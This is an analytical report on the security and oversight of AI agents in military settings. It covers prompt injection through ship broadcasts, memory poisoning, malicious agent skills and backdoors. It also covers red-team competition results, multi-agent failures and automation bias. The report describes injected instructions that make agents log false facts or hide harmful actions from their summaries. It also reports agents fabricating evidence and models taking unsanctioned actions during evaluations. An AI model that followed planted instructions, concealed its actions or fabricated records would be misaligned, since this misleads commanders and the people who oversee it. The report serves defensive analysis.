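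Richard and colleagues warn that configuration records would still show an unchanged system, so nothing would prompt new tests. A navy could save a copy of the memory with each version number, which would let investigators reconstruct what the agent had in memory at the time of an error. Restoring an earlier copy could also remove a false entry, but would discard every valid entry added since.

### How an attacker turns text into action

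Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it processes as text, with no dependable boundary between them. Richard and colleagues trace the research on attacks through outside material to work by Greshake and colleagues in 2023, when such attacks mostly threatened early applications built around chat models. This weakness is more serious in agents because they can act on a planted instruction.

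Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, cite a British finding that it may be impossible to eliminate prompt injection entirely. In their comment to American standards officials, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, they also note that an attacker needs no access to government systems, since an email or outside document can carry the malicious instruction.

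A crew could attack the ship agent by typing an instruction into their ship's broadcast that tells any reader to treat the vessel as already inspected. A format check would accept the message because it contains only ordinary letters. The agent would then record the vessel as inspected, and the next watch would inherit the entry. If the agent also has authority to redirect patrol aircraft, it might send one elsewhere.

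The crew could achieve much the same result by reporting a false position, without including any instruction. A filter that looks for hidden commands would not catch a false report, so defenders have to check the facts as well as the wording.

Once the false entry is in memory, the attack can continue after the message that created the entry is gone. Siskind and colleagues describe a related risk in public sources, citing the Russian "Pravda" network, which spreads disinformation that can affect what language models produce. An agent might cite such material in a report, which the next agent could mistake for a separate source. Two reports would then seem to support each other although both came from the same falsehood.

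Attackers can also tamper with the tools an agent uses. In February 2026 Koi, a security company, found 824 malicious "skills" among about 10,700 (about 8%) on ClawHub, an open marketplace for agent add-ons. A defence ministry that vets its tools should do better, but the finding shows that attackers already use this route. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker may be able to get an agent to pick a malicious tool by writing a persuasive description for it.

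A backdoor is harder to find because the model or tool behaves normally until a particular phrase or pattern triggers it. Siskind and colleagues cite BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that Chinese state hackers placed in widely used business infrastructure. BRICKSTORM is evidence of those hackers' patience and skill, but it compromised conventional systems rather than AI agents.

An agent's permissions determine how much damage any of these attacks can do. Siskind and colleagues argue that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which an agent had permission to do something it should never have been able to do, though they give no count to support "most". The argument is still useful to defenders, because an organisation can change an agent's permissions much more easily than it can find every way to deceive its model.

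### Measured attack success

Tests show that a single prompt injection attempt is unlikely to succeed, but attackers can try many times. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse a large public competition to attack 13 leading models. The company Gray Swan ran the competition, and CAISI worked with it, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

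Competitors had to make an agent take a harmful action while its final reply gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results are especially relevant to a watch officer who reads only the agent's summary, because the summary would not reveal a successful attack.

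If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the success rate of one attempt. At 0.5%, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. At 8.5%, ten attempts would give a 59% chance. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better, while a navy that notices the first few attempts could block the rest.

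A larger competition tested 22 agents with 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 led to breaches such as unauthorised data access or illicit financial actions. Nearly all the agents broke most of the tested policies within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked against one model often worked against others, so an adversary could practise on a commercial model before attacking a military agent. Developers have since replaced many of the models in both competitions, so the exact rates are a weak guide to agents in late 2026.

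Based on CAISI's experiments with this kind of attack, which it calls agent hijacking, NIST advises evaluators to adapt their attacks, because a system that resists known ones may fail against new ones. It also recommends repeating attempts and reporting results separately for each task. An average could hide a serious failure if an agent resisted attacks on 99 of 100 tasks but failed on the one that sends files outside the network.

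### Advice from the five countries

NSA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 30 April and encouraged defence organisations to apply it. The guidance, written by cyber agencies from five countries, divides the risks into five groups.

| Risk group | How the risk arises | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires | An attacker takes over a minor tool and gains a procurement agent's power to change contracts and approve payments |
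| Design and configuration | Builders grant broad access, check it only once or separate systems poorly | A customer support agent keeps using old permissions after an attacker compromises its scheduling tool |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way or follows a malicious request | A user asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
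| Structure | Connected agents and tools pass faults to one another | An overloaded group of agents accepts invented results as true |
| Accountability | Many small decisions hide the cause of an error | Nobody can tell which of several agents caused a wrong payment |

In the procurement example, the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and staff take longer to notice the attack. The agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity and keys, and that systems refuse any agent missing from a trusted register. This would let a navy distinguish the ship agent's requests from those of an officer or another agent, but it would not reveal that someone had deceived the ship agent.

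Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The agencies advise organisations to check permissions at every request, because permissions granted at start-up may no longer be right. For high-impact actions, agents should receive credentials only when they need them, and they should never be able to extend their own permissions. The ship agent could then read radar data all day but receive authority to redirect an aircraft only for a single approved request.

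Isolation limits how far an attack can spread if these controls fail. The agencies recommend keeping high-risk agents in separate parts of the network and denying them write access to their own logs. The logs should cover an agent's tool calls, changes to its memory and the information it retrieved, as well as its final answer. The agencies acknowledge that these logs can become so large and repetitive that staff struggle to find the important entries.

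They also recommend human approval for actions that are hard to reverse or where a mistake could do serious harm. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an attacker could bypass approval by persuading the agent that an action is routine.

The agencies advise organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and add access gradually. But permissions alone do not determine an agent's risk. The ship agent may only be able to read and report, yet a commander may rely on its report when deciding whether to fire. The guidance is more helpful for dealing with harmful actions than with inaccurate reports, although it does tell organisations to confirm critical outputs against several sources.

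The guidance also lists dozens of practices but gives no measurements of how much each one reduces the risk. Some of the practices rely on AI, such as using another agent to check new tasks against policy, and the same planted text might mislead both agents.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added to this advice in August 2026. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, issued a statement on 4 August after AI models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet during evaluations, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. The NCSC followed with practical advice on 20 August. According to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026), it warned that risk increases with autonomy and urged organisations to limit access, monitor agents and be able to shut them down immediately.

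SC Magazine UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* reports that the centre also told organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards. The advice is interim, and formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. An emergency shutdown would stop the ship agent from acting but leave its false entries in the picture. The agent could also repeat its mistake if staff restarted it without repairing its memory.

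### The cost of restricting an agent

Each restriction removes something that makes an agent useful. If the ship agent could read only a fixed list of sources, an attacker would have fewer ways to reach it, but it might miss the one aircraft report that identifies a warship. If the navy cleared the agent's memory after every watch, it would delete valid entries along with false ones. Peng and colleagues designed four-task sequences that depend on stored information, and agents without memory completed none of the tasks correctly and safely.

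Governments also lose out when they are too cautious. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* argues that American agencies could gain enormously from agents but fail to deploy them because of security fears and a risk-averse culture. The institute quotes CAISI as saying these concerns "hinder adoption today". Defence staff have nonetheless built agents in large numbers, so such concerns are probably a greater obstacle for agents that handle sensitive data or act on live systems, where an attack would do the most harm.

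An organisation can restrict some of an agent's abilities more than others. The ship agent could read widely if it had few powers to act, or redirect aircraft if it read only authenticated military reports. Secrets are most at risk when an agent can read outside text, access secrets and send messages beyond the network, because an attacker could use the text to tell it which secrets to send. Removing any one of these abilities would block that attack, so the navy can give up the one it needs least.

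### Protections that work when the model fails

Safety training, instructions to ignore suspicious text and the agent's own confidence all depend on the model detecting an attack, so they can fail together. Protections that rely on software or people outside the model can still work after an attacker has deceived it.

| Protection | What it can still prevent | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
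| Limited permissions | Actions for which the agent has no credentials | Harmful use of the permissions it has |
| A rule check before each tool call | Actions that break a written rule | Harmful actions that the rules allow |
| Isolation | Access to other networks and changes to the logs | Damage within the isolated system |
| Human approval | Harmful actions that the person rejects | Actions the person approves because of the same false information |
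| Source labels written by separate software | An inference that looks like a sensor report | A false report from a genuine source |
| Backups | Permanent loss of data | Leaked secrets and physical damage |

Richard and colleagues describe rule checks that run between the model's output and the tool. Separate software reads each proposed call and blocks it if it breaks a rule, for example by redirecting an aircraft without authorisation. The check does not depend on why the agent made the request, so a persuasive planted message has no effect on it. But a requirement to keep the picture accurate is harder to write as a rule than a ban on redirecting aircraft without approval.

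Protecting the picture therefore requires rules about what counts as evidence as well as what the agent may do. A navy could store sensor reports where the agent can read but not change them, and keep the agent's conclusions separately. It could also use software that requires detections from two independent sensors before the agent can mark an unknown contact as harmless. Even if a false broadcast completely deceived the model, the attacker would still have to deceive the sensors.

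## Teams of agents and shared models

A headquarters can also split a job among several subagents under an orchestrator, which can save time. If planning takes 20 minutes for supply, 30 for strikes and 15 for intelligence collection, three subagents working at once need 30 minutes, while one agent doing each part in turn needs 65. Each subagent can specialise, and one can check another's work. Teams may also be more capable. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did.

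Reliable agents do not necessarily make a reliable team. When engineers join two conventional components, they fix the interface in advance and can test each side against it. Between agents, the interface is usually text that one agent writes during the task and another interprets. A tester who examines the second agent alone has to supply that text, so the test gives little evidence of how the agent will handle what the first one writes. Richard and colleagues describe four ways a team can fail as a result. Valid outputs can contradict each other, errors can seem more credible as agents pass them on, the team can behave in ways that no member would alone, and the way agents are connected can affect the outcome.

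### Valid plans that contradict each other

Richard and colleagues illustrate the first problem with the same hypothetical planning agent that gave two staffs different plans. Suppose a commander orders the agent to move a brigade across a river but gives no dates. Each of its three subagents must then assume where the brigade will be.

| Subagent | Assumption about the brigade | Plan |
|---|---|---|
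| Supply | It crosses the main bridge on Tuesday | Send fuel over the bridge on Wednesday |
| Strike | It stays on the near bank until Thursday | Destroy the bridge on Wednesday to stop enemy tanks |
| Collection | It crosses at a ford 20 km to the north | Send every drone to the ford |

Each plan makes sense under its own assumption. But if the brigade crosses on Tuesday, the air strike cuts off its fuel the next day while the drones watch an empty ford. Testing each subagent alone would not reveal this fault, because it lies in how the plans combine. In a human staff, the supply officer would probably have asked the strike planners about the bridge. The orchestrator replaces those conversations and the checks they provided. It might detect the conflict, or it might write a fluent summary that leaves out the dates.

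*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, recommends that agents pass information in fixed fields instead of free text. If every plan had to state the brigade's position for each day, ordinary software could compare the entries and reject plans that disagree. An empty field would also prompt agents to ask for the missing information instead of guessing. Alternatively, the orchestrator could give all three subagents the same timetable. That would prevent the contradiction, but an error in the timetable would spoil all three plans, and comparing the plans would not reveal it.

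*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides early evidence of how common such failures are. It identifies 14 kinds of failure from 150 records of agent teams at work, and groups them into poor system design, misalignment between agents and weak checking of results. Expert readers agreed closely on how to label the failures, and a language model then labelled more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. About a third of the failures were breakdowns between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. The teams used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, mostly for coding and mathematics, so the list is more useful today as a checklist for testers than as a measure of how often each failure occurs.

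### Errors that gain authority

Agents can start to treat a guess as fact when they pass it to one another, just as a single agent can with a guess in its memory. One agent might write that an image shows a possible missile launcher. The next might list a launcher in its summary, and a third might plan a strike on "the launcher identified earlier". The claim now appears in three documents, though no agent has added any evidence.

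Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. When a Claude model was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Mixing models from different companies was not enough to stop the error.

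Later agents are often poor at catching earlier mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of teams with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the other agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two similar failures in forecasting teams. In one, later agents produced a confident probability from thin evidence. In the other, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. These are individual cases, but the second suggests that discussion can be an unreliable safeguard. If agents answer before seeing one another's views, a person can at least examine where they disagree.

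### Behaviour that no single agent shows

A team can also do things that its members would refuse to do alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which a malicious user got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two apparently safe models, but less than 3% of the time by attacking either model alone.

Srinivasan and colleagues found a safety gap that arose without any attacker. They compared five Claude models working alone with teams of nine copies, one manager and eight coders. The main task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 27 of them, the minimum needed to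 reach 95%, would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment measured which goal the agents sacrificed, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

Software built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than software the same model built alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 for the two other models. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the other models. A buyer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of the same model alone, or even from tests of the same team on different work.

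Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Coders that were each responsible for one module often did not test the finished software, so they did not notice that it missed patients. Those that did notice were less likely to fix the problem than an agent working alone was.

| Arrangement | Safety gain over the basic team | Share of gain explained by testing, finding and fixing harm |
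|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any file. The manager wrote the document of safety requirements before dividing up the work. It seems to have helped by making the coders more cautious, since they did not test more often. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work.

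The explanation is less certain than the gap. A Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour after learning how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its labels. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the results of the news task less well. All the teams used Claude models. Still, a planning team could adopt the same remedy by having one agent check the combined plan and letting it change any part. But an attacker who deceived that agent could then change any part too.

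### How the agents are connected

Agents can pass work along a chain, report to a central orchestrator or all talk to one another. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six multi-agent frameworks in *From Spark to Fire* and found that one small error could grow into a false consensus as agents reused each other's messages. How the agents were connected affected how the error spread, and errors were especially dangerous in a central agent whose output many others read.

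*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In groups built from eight small models, four of the models reliably came to agree on false claims however the researchers connected them. The outcome depended on each model's tendencies and the wording of its instructions. The two studies measured different things, since Xie and colleagues tracked an error through shared work while the other study examined how opinions converge. Neither study shows which arrangement will suit a particular headquarters' planning team.

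A checking step seems a safer choice than any particular way of connecting agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams made roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many task errors as a single agent, and that designs with verification contained errors better than agents working independently.

Claims that a new way of coordinating agents improves results also need care, because chance can produce similar gains. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 simulated retail tasks with and without a coordination tool, at a stage when the tool had nothing to pass on and so could not help. Success rates differed by 10 percentage points in one round and not at all in the next. Across both rounds, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −2 to +12 points. They compared ten published results for coordination designs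 with this range, and seven were gains of less than 12 points.

The evidence does not fully support Richard and colleagues' conclusion that the gains are smaller than the teams' own run-to-run variation. The 12-point figure comes from one model on one benchmark, and the differences were close to zero on airline tasks. The ten results come from eight papers with different models, tasks and measures, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the comparison illustrative. Some of the gains may well be real. There is a stronger case for larger tests. To detect an improvement from 50% to 55%, testers would need about 1,565 tasks for each design, or about 1,000 if both designs attempt the same tasks.

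### Agents that share a model

Shared errors weaken cross-checking just as they weaken repeated runs. Suppose two agents review a plan and each misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1% of errors (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss exactly the same errors, both miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

P = q² + r × q(1 − q)

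where q is each checker's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same model. At those values, the two checkers would together miss between 5.8% and 9.7% of errors.

Adding more copies helps surprisingly little. The number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth is

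N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Ten copies of an agent count as about 1.7 independent votes when the correlation between their votes is 0.53, and as about one when it is 0.97. A commander who hears that ten agents agree may therefore have little more evidence than a single agent would provide.

Buying from different suppliers reduces this problem but does not remove it, because their models learn from much of the same public text. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors matched more often between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.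 Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5% right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

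Other results favour cross-checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which voting among three agent-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a vote among three agents masked 36 of 37 individual failures, but those failures came from only a few of the seven substances tested, so the lack of overlap may have been luck. Both results suggest that a headquarters should measure how often its checkers miss the same errors rather than rely on the suppliers' names.

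Even checking agents that run on different models work from the same order and often the same reports, so a separate sensor or an officer who has not seen the agents' answer gives better confirmation. Shared models also create a risk across a whole force, because one flaw could affect planning, intelligence and cyber agents at once, including any backups.

### Coalitions

In a coalition, no single authority controls the whole team. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical operation in which each ally runs its own agent under national rules of engagement, classification and authorisation. The agents send written summaries to a coalition orchestrator, which combines them for joint decisions.

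The same words can mean different things when allies' agents follow different rules. Suppose one ally's rules allow an attack on a radar site after one sensor has identified it, while another's require two. The first ally's agent reports a site as "cleared for attack", and the orchestrator assigns it to the second ally's aircraft. The second ally's commander may reject the option and lose time, or may assume that two sensors have identified the site.

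Classification can hide the information needed to settle such differences. An agent with secret intelligence about a minefield might be able to send only the warning "avoid the channel". The orchestrator could give this less weight than another ally's detailed but mistaken assurance that the channel is safe. Secrecy can also hide the fact that two allies' reports are not independent. Both may report the same threat because they got the information from a third ally or use the same commercial model, and neither may be free to disclose this.

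Some failures arise only when agents have different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists one it calls undiscovered capability, which has no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy. In a coalition, for example, an ally could have a suitable aircraft nearby without the other members' agents ever learning of it.

Conversely, an orchestrator that sees too much can leak secrets. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models leaked private information in about 40% of summaries of multi-party meetings, despite explicit instructions to protect it. They recommend giving agents placeholders instead of secret values, with separate software that checks permissions before filling in the real ones. A coalition agent could then plan around "site 7" without knowing where it is. But the plan might still reveal the location, for example if every ship's route avoids the same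 empty patch of sea.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. When a new ally's agent joins, it changes who exchanges information with whom, possibly without any national authority's approval, and makes the previous certification out of date. If a joint plan then fails, each ally can inspect and correct its own agent but cannot order changes to the others'. The coalition could make one agent the safety lead, as in the sepsis experiment, but the allies would first have to agree whose agent to use and which national plans it may change.

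## Whether human supervisors can catch mistakes

Armed forces often count on a person to approve, reject or stop what an agent does. This protects them only if that person notices mistakes in time. Drawing on research into how people work with machines, Richard and colleagues say a supervisor needs an accurate idea of what the system is doing and where it is likely to fail, the authority to intervene, enough time to act before harm occurs, and a manageable workload.

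One of their hypothetical agents assigns tasks to military units and reassigns them as the units' condition changes. Suppose it works in a division headquarters, where an officer must approve each change. An engineer company that was about to build a bridge over a river reports that its equipment has broken down. The agent proposes to give the bridge-building task to a second company, give the second company's road repairs to a third, and send a fuel convoy over the new bridge.

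To judge these proposals, the officer needs to know why the agent chose the second company and what it is likely to propose next. Both are hard to know because the agent's memory changes and the same situation may lead to different proposals on different days. In the studies that Richard and colleagues reviewed, displays that showed operators more about how a system works generally improved their awareness and performance. But some displays took more mental effort to use, and some explanations made people rely on the system too much by making its output seem more plausible. Supervisors also cannot count on the agent's written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that such reasoning is becoming less useful for oversight.

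The officer has formal authority to reject any of the three proposals, but the proposals depend on one another. If the officer rejects only the first, nobody builds the crossing, the second company has no work and the convoy heads for a bridge that does not exist. Rejecting proposals is of limited use unless the officer can see how they fit together and change them as a group.

Heavy fighting changes the condition of many units at once, so the officer runs short of time when it is most needed. There is also more to check, because the amount depends on how fast the agent produces output, not on the number of staff. Studies of people supervising remote vehicles or several machines found that the time available was one of the best predictors of how well they took over, and often mattered more than experience.

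### The arithmetic of review

An officer who needs two minutes to check a recommendation can review 30 an hour. If the agent produces 120 an hour, the officer can give each one 30 seconds, or check 30 properly and leave the other 90 unread. Four officers could check them all properly, but they would also have to keep track of one another's decisions.

An officer could check a random quarter of an agent's recommendations for two minutes each, or use the same total time to check all of them for thirty seconds each. If a two-minute check finds 90% of errors, checking a quarter of the recommendations finds 22.5% of all errors (0.25 × 0.9). Checking everything would catch more if thirty-second checks found more than 22.5% of errors. Before choosing, a headquarters could run an exercise to measure how much people miss in thirty seconds.

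A supervisor who can handle the average rate of recommendations can also fall behind when many arrive at once. One officer could check 30 recommendations an hour if they arrived evenly. But if a bombardment damages several units and all 30 arrive within ten minutes, the officer still needs an hour to check them, so the last one waits about 50 minutes. By then the units may have moved or run out of fuel. The agent could replace its outdated recommendations, but the officer would have to check each replacement too.

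### What a high approval rate can mean

Suppose the officer approves 98% of the agent's reassignments. Even if the officer never rejects a correct recommendation, the agent's error rate could be 2% or much higher, depending on how many mistakes the officer misses.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are correct | 98% | 90% |
| Errors that the officer catches | All | One in five |
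| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong orders sent, at 120 recommendations an hour | None | 9.6 an hour |

The officer approves almost everything Agent A proposes because almost all of it is right, but approves Agent B's proposals out of habit, without really checking them. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. If officers approve nearly everything, the agent in effect makes the decisions, although a person is still formally responsible for each one.

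### Loss of awareness and automation bias

A good agent can make supervision worse. Research that Richard and colleagues cite, including a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris, found that people who monitor automation detect its failures later and take in information more passively. They also need time to work out what is happening before they can intervene. More automation generally improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but it leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. For example, an officer who has assigned units by hand all night probably knows which company is exhausted, while one who has only approved an agent's assignments may have to find out during an emergency.

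Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Failures in the automated tracking and identification systems contributed to the accidents, as did an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

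To study this tendency, the researchers surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and did this ten times. After most answers, they received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people more willing to defer to it than none. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how often people deferred, not how often they made mistakes. The participants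 were members of the public, not national security staff.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer from the picture, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill and knowledge of AI.

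The cadets were therefore less than half as likely to follow bad advice, but military training may not be the reason. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and the statistical adjustment may not fully correct for this difference. The cadets also took the test in 2025, when AI tools were more familiar than in 2022, when the public took it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

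Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably far too high. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in about 44% of those rounds, would produce about 519 trials with advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer, and they reported 516. The count therefore seems to include cadets who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

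The cadets switched more often when the researchers described their adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still being tested (4.6%). This is sensible if the description is accurate. But if an agent's memory has changed since it was tested, users could be relying on test results that no longer apply.

Reliability can also increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. The aircraft test did not cover errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system gives no alert. Omissions may matter more than bad advice when an agent selects what a commander sees.

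### How people check agents in practice

Programmers provide some of the best evidence on how people supervise agents, because they use agents heavily and researchers can check whether the code is right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six programming tasks each. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that failed an automatic check in two, and made a hidden error that passed the check in the other two. The researchers warned participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read, test and edit the code, and moved on once it passed the check and they were satisfied.

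They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's confidence in an output is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For the unit-reassignment agent, this suggests choosing supervisors who understand engineering and supply over those who have used many agents.

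Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairs, so the difference does not prove that longer checks find more errors. Typing rate and the amount of cursor movement did not distinguish successful supervisors from unsuccessful ones. Successful supervisors spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A headquarters that judged supervisors by their typing and cursor activity could therefore reward the wrong behaviour.

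Developers also take shortcuts when they oversee agents in their daily work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers set limits beforehand, agreed plans with their agents and reviewed the results, but rarely watched the agents at work. They often assumed that an agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the rest. When they lacked knowledge of a subject, some simply trusted the agent. One gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although different models can make the same mistake.

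The developers took these shortcuts partly because there was so much code. They usually gave agents small tasks that were easy to check afterwards, and one developer still read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system. But correcting an agent halfway through a task often failed, and one developer described having to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again. An officer could not start again as easily if the agent had already moved half the division's engineers.

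None of these studies tested military staff supervising an agent. Officers may be more careful because more is at stake, but they have fewer ways to check an agent's work. A programmer can run the code, while an officer may discover a bad reassignment only when a company arrives without fuel.

### Davidovic's argument about human judgment

An officer who carefully checks everything on the screen can still miss what the agent left out. Davidovic (2026), a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that this makes some agents unsuitable for lethal decisions. The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Davidovic's argument concerns agents that combine data from many sources or manage a battle.

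In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells an agent that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent compares all the sensor data, finds that three cameras recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and gives a probable answer. With older software, someone would have had to program that kind of search in advance. She identifies four features that make agents better at such work.

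| Feature | Why it is useful | Judgment that moves to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | The agent can direct another sensor without asking | When the evidence is sufficient and when to consult a person |
| Interpretation | It can reconcile conflicting reports | What the evidence means |
| Goal-seeking | It can divide an order into subgoals and reorder them | What the commander's intent requires |
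| Memory | It can use past events to interpret new ones | Which past events matter and how much confidence is enough |

Her argument has five steps:

1. Initiative, interpretation, goal-seeking and memory are what make agents useful for combining data and managing battles.
2. Each of these features moves judgment from a person to the agent.
3. Most proposals for governing AI in war require human judgment over lethal force. To serve its purpose, that judgment must be a main part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
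4. The selection and interpretation of data are often the main reasons why forces strike one target and not another.
5. If an agent does that work, human judgment is no longer a main part of the explanation. Using such agents in lethal decisions is therefore incompatible with the requirement.

Davidovic considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgment when they develop and test the agent. She accepts that people do not have to decide every step. But she argues that those earlier judgments are too remote from the result to explain it when an agent sets its own subgoals and uses its memory to change its plans.

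Another objection is that people could oversee the agent while it works. Davidovic replies that the agent makes too many decisions for anyone to follow in real time, so a second AI system would have to monitor it. The people in charge would then be judging whether the monitoring worked rather than whether the target was the right one. She leaves open whether this indirect oversight could be enough.

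The last objection is that the agent only prepares information and a person still decides whether to attack. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was seen nearby and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. If the prosecutor charges the suspect, the main explanation for the mistake is the missing video, not the prosecutor's reasoning.

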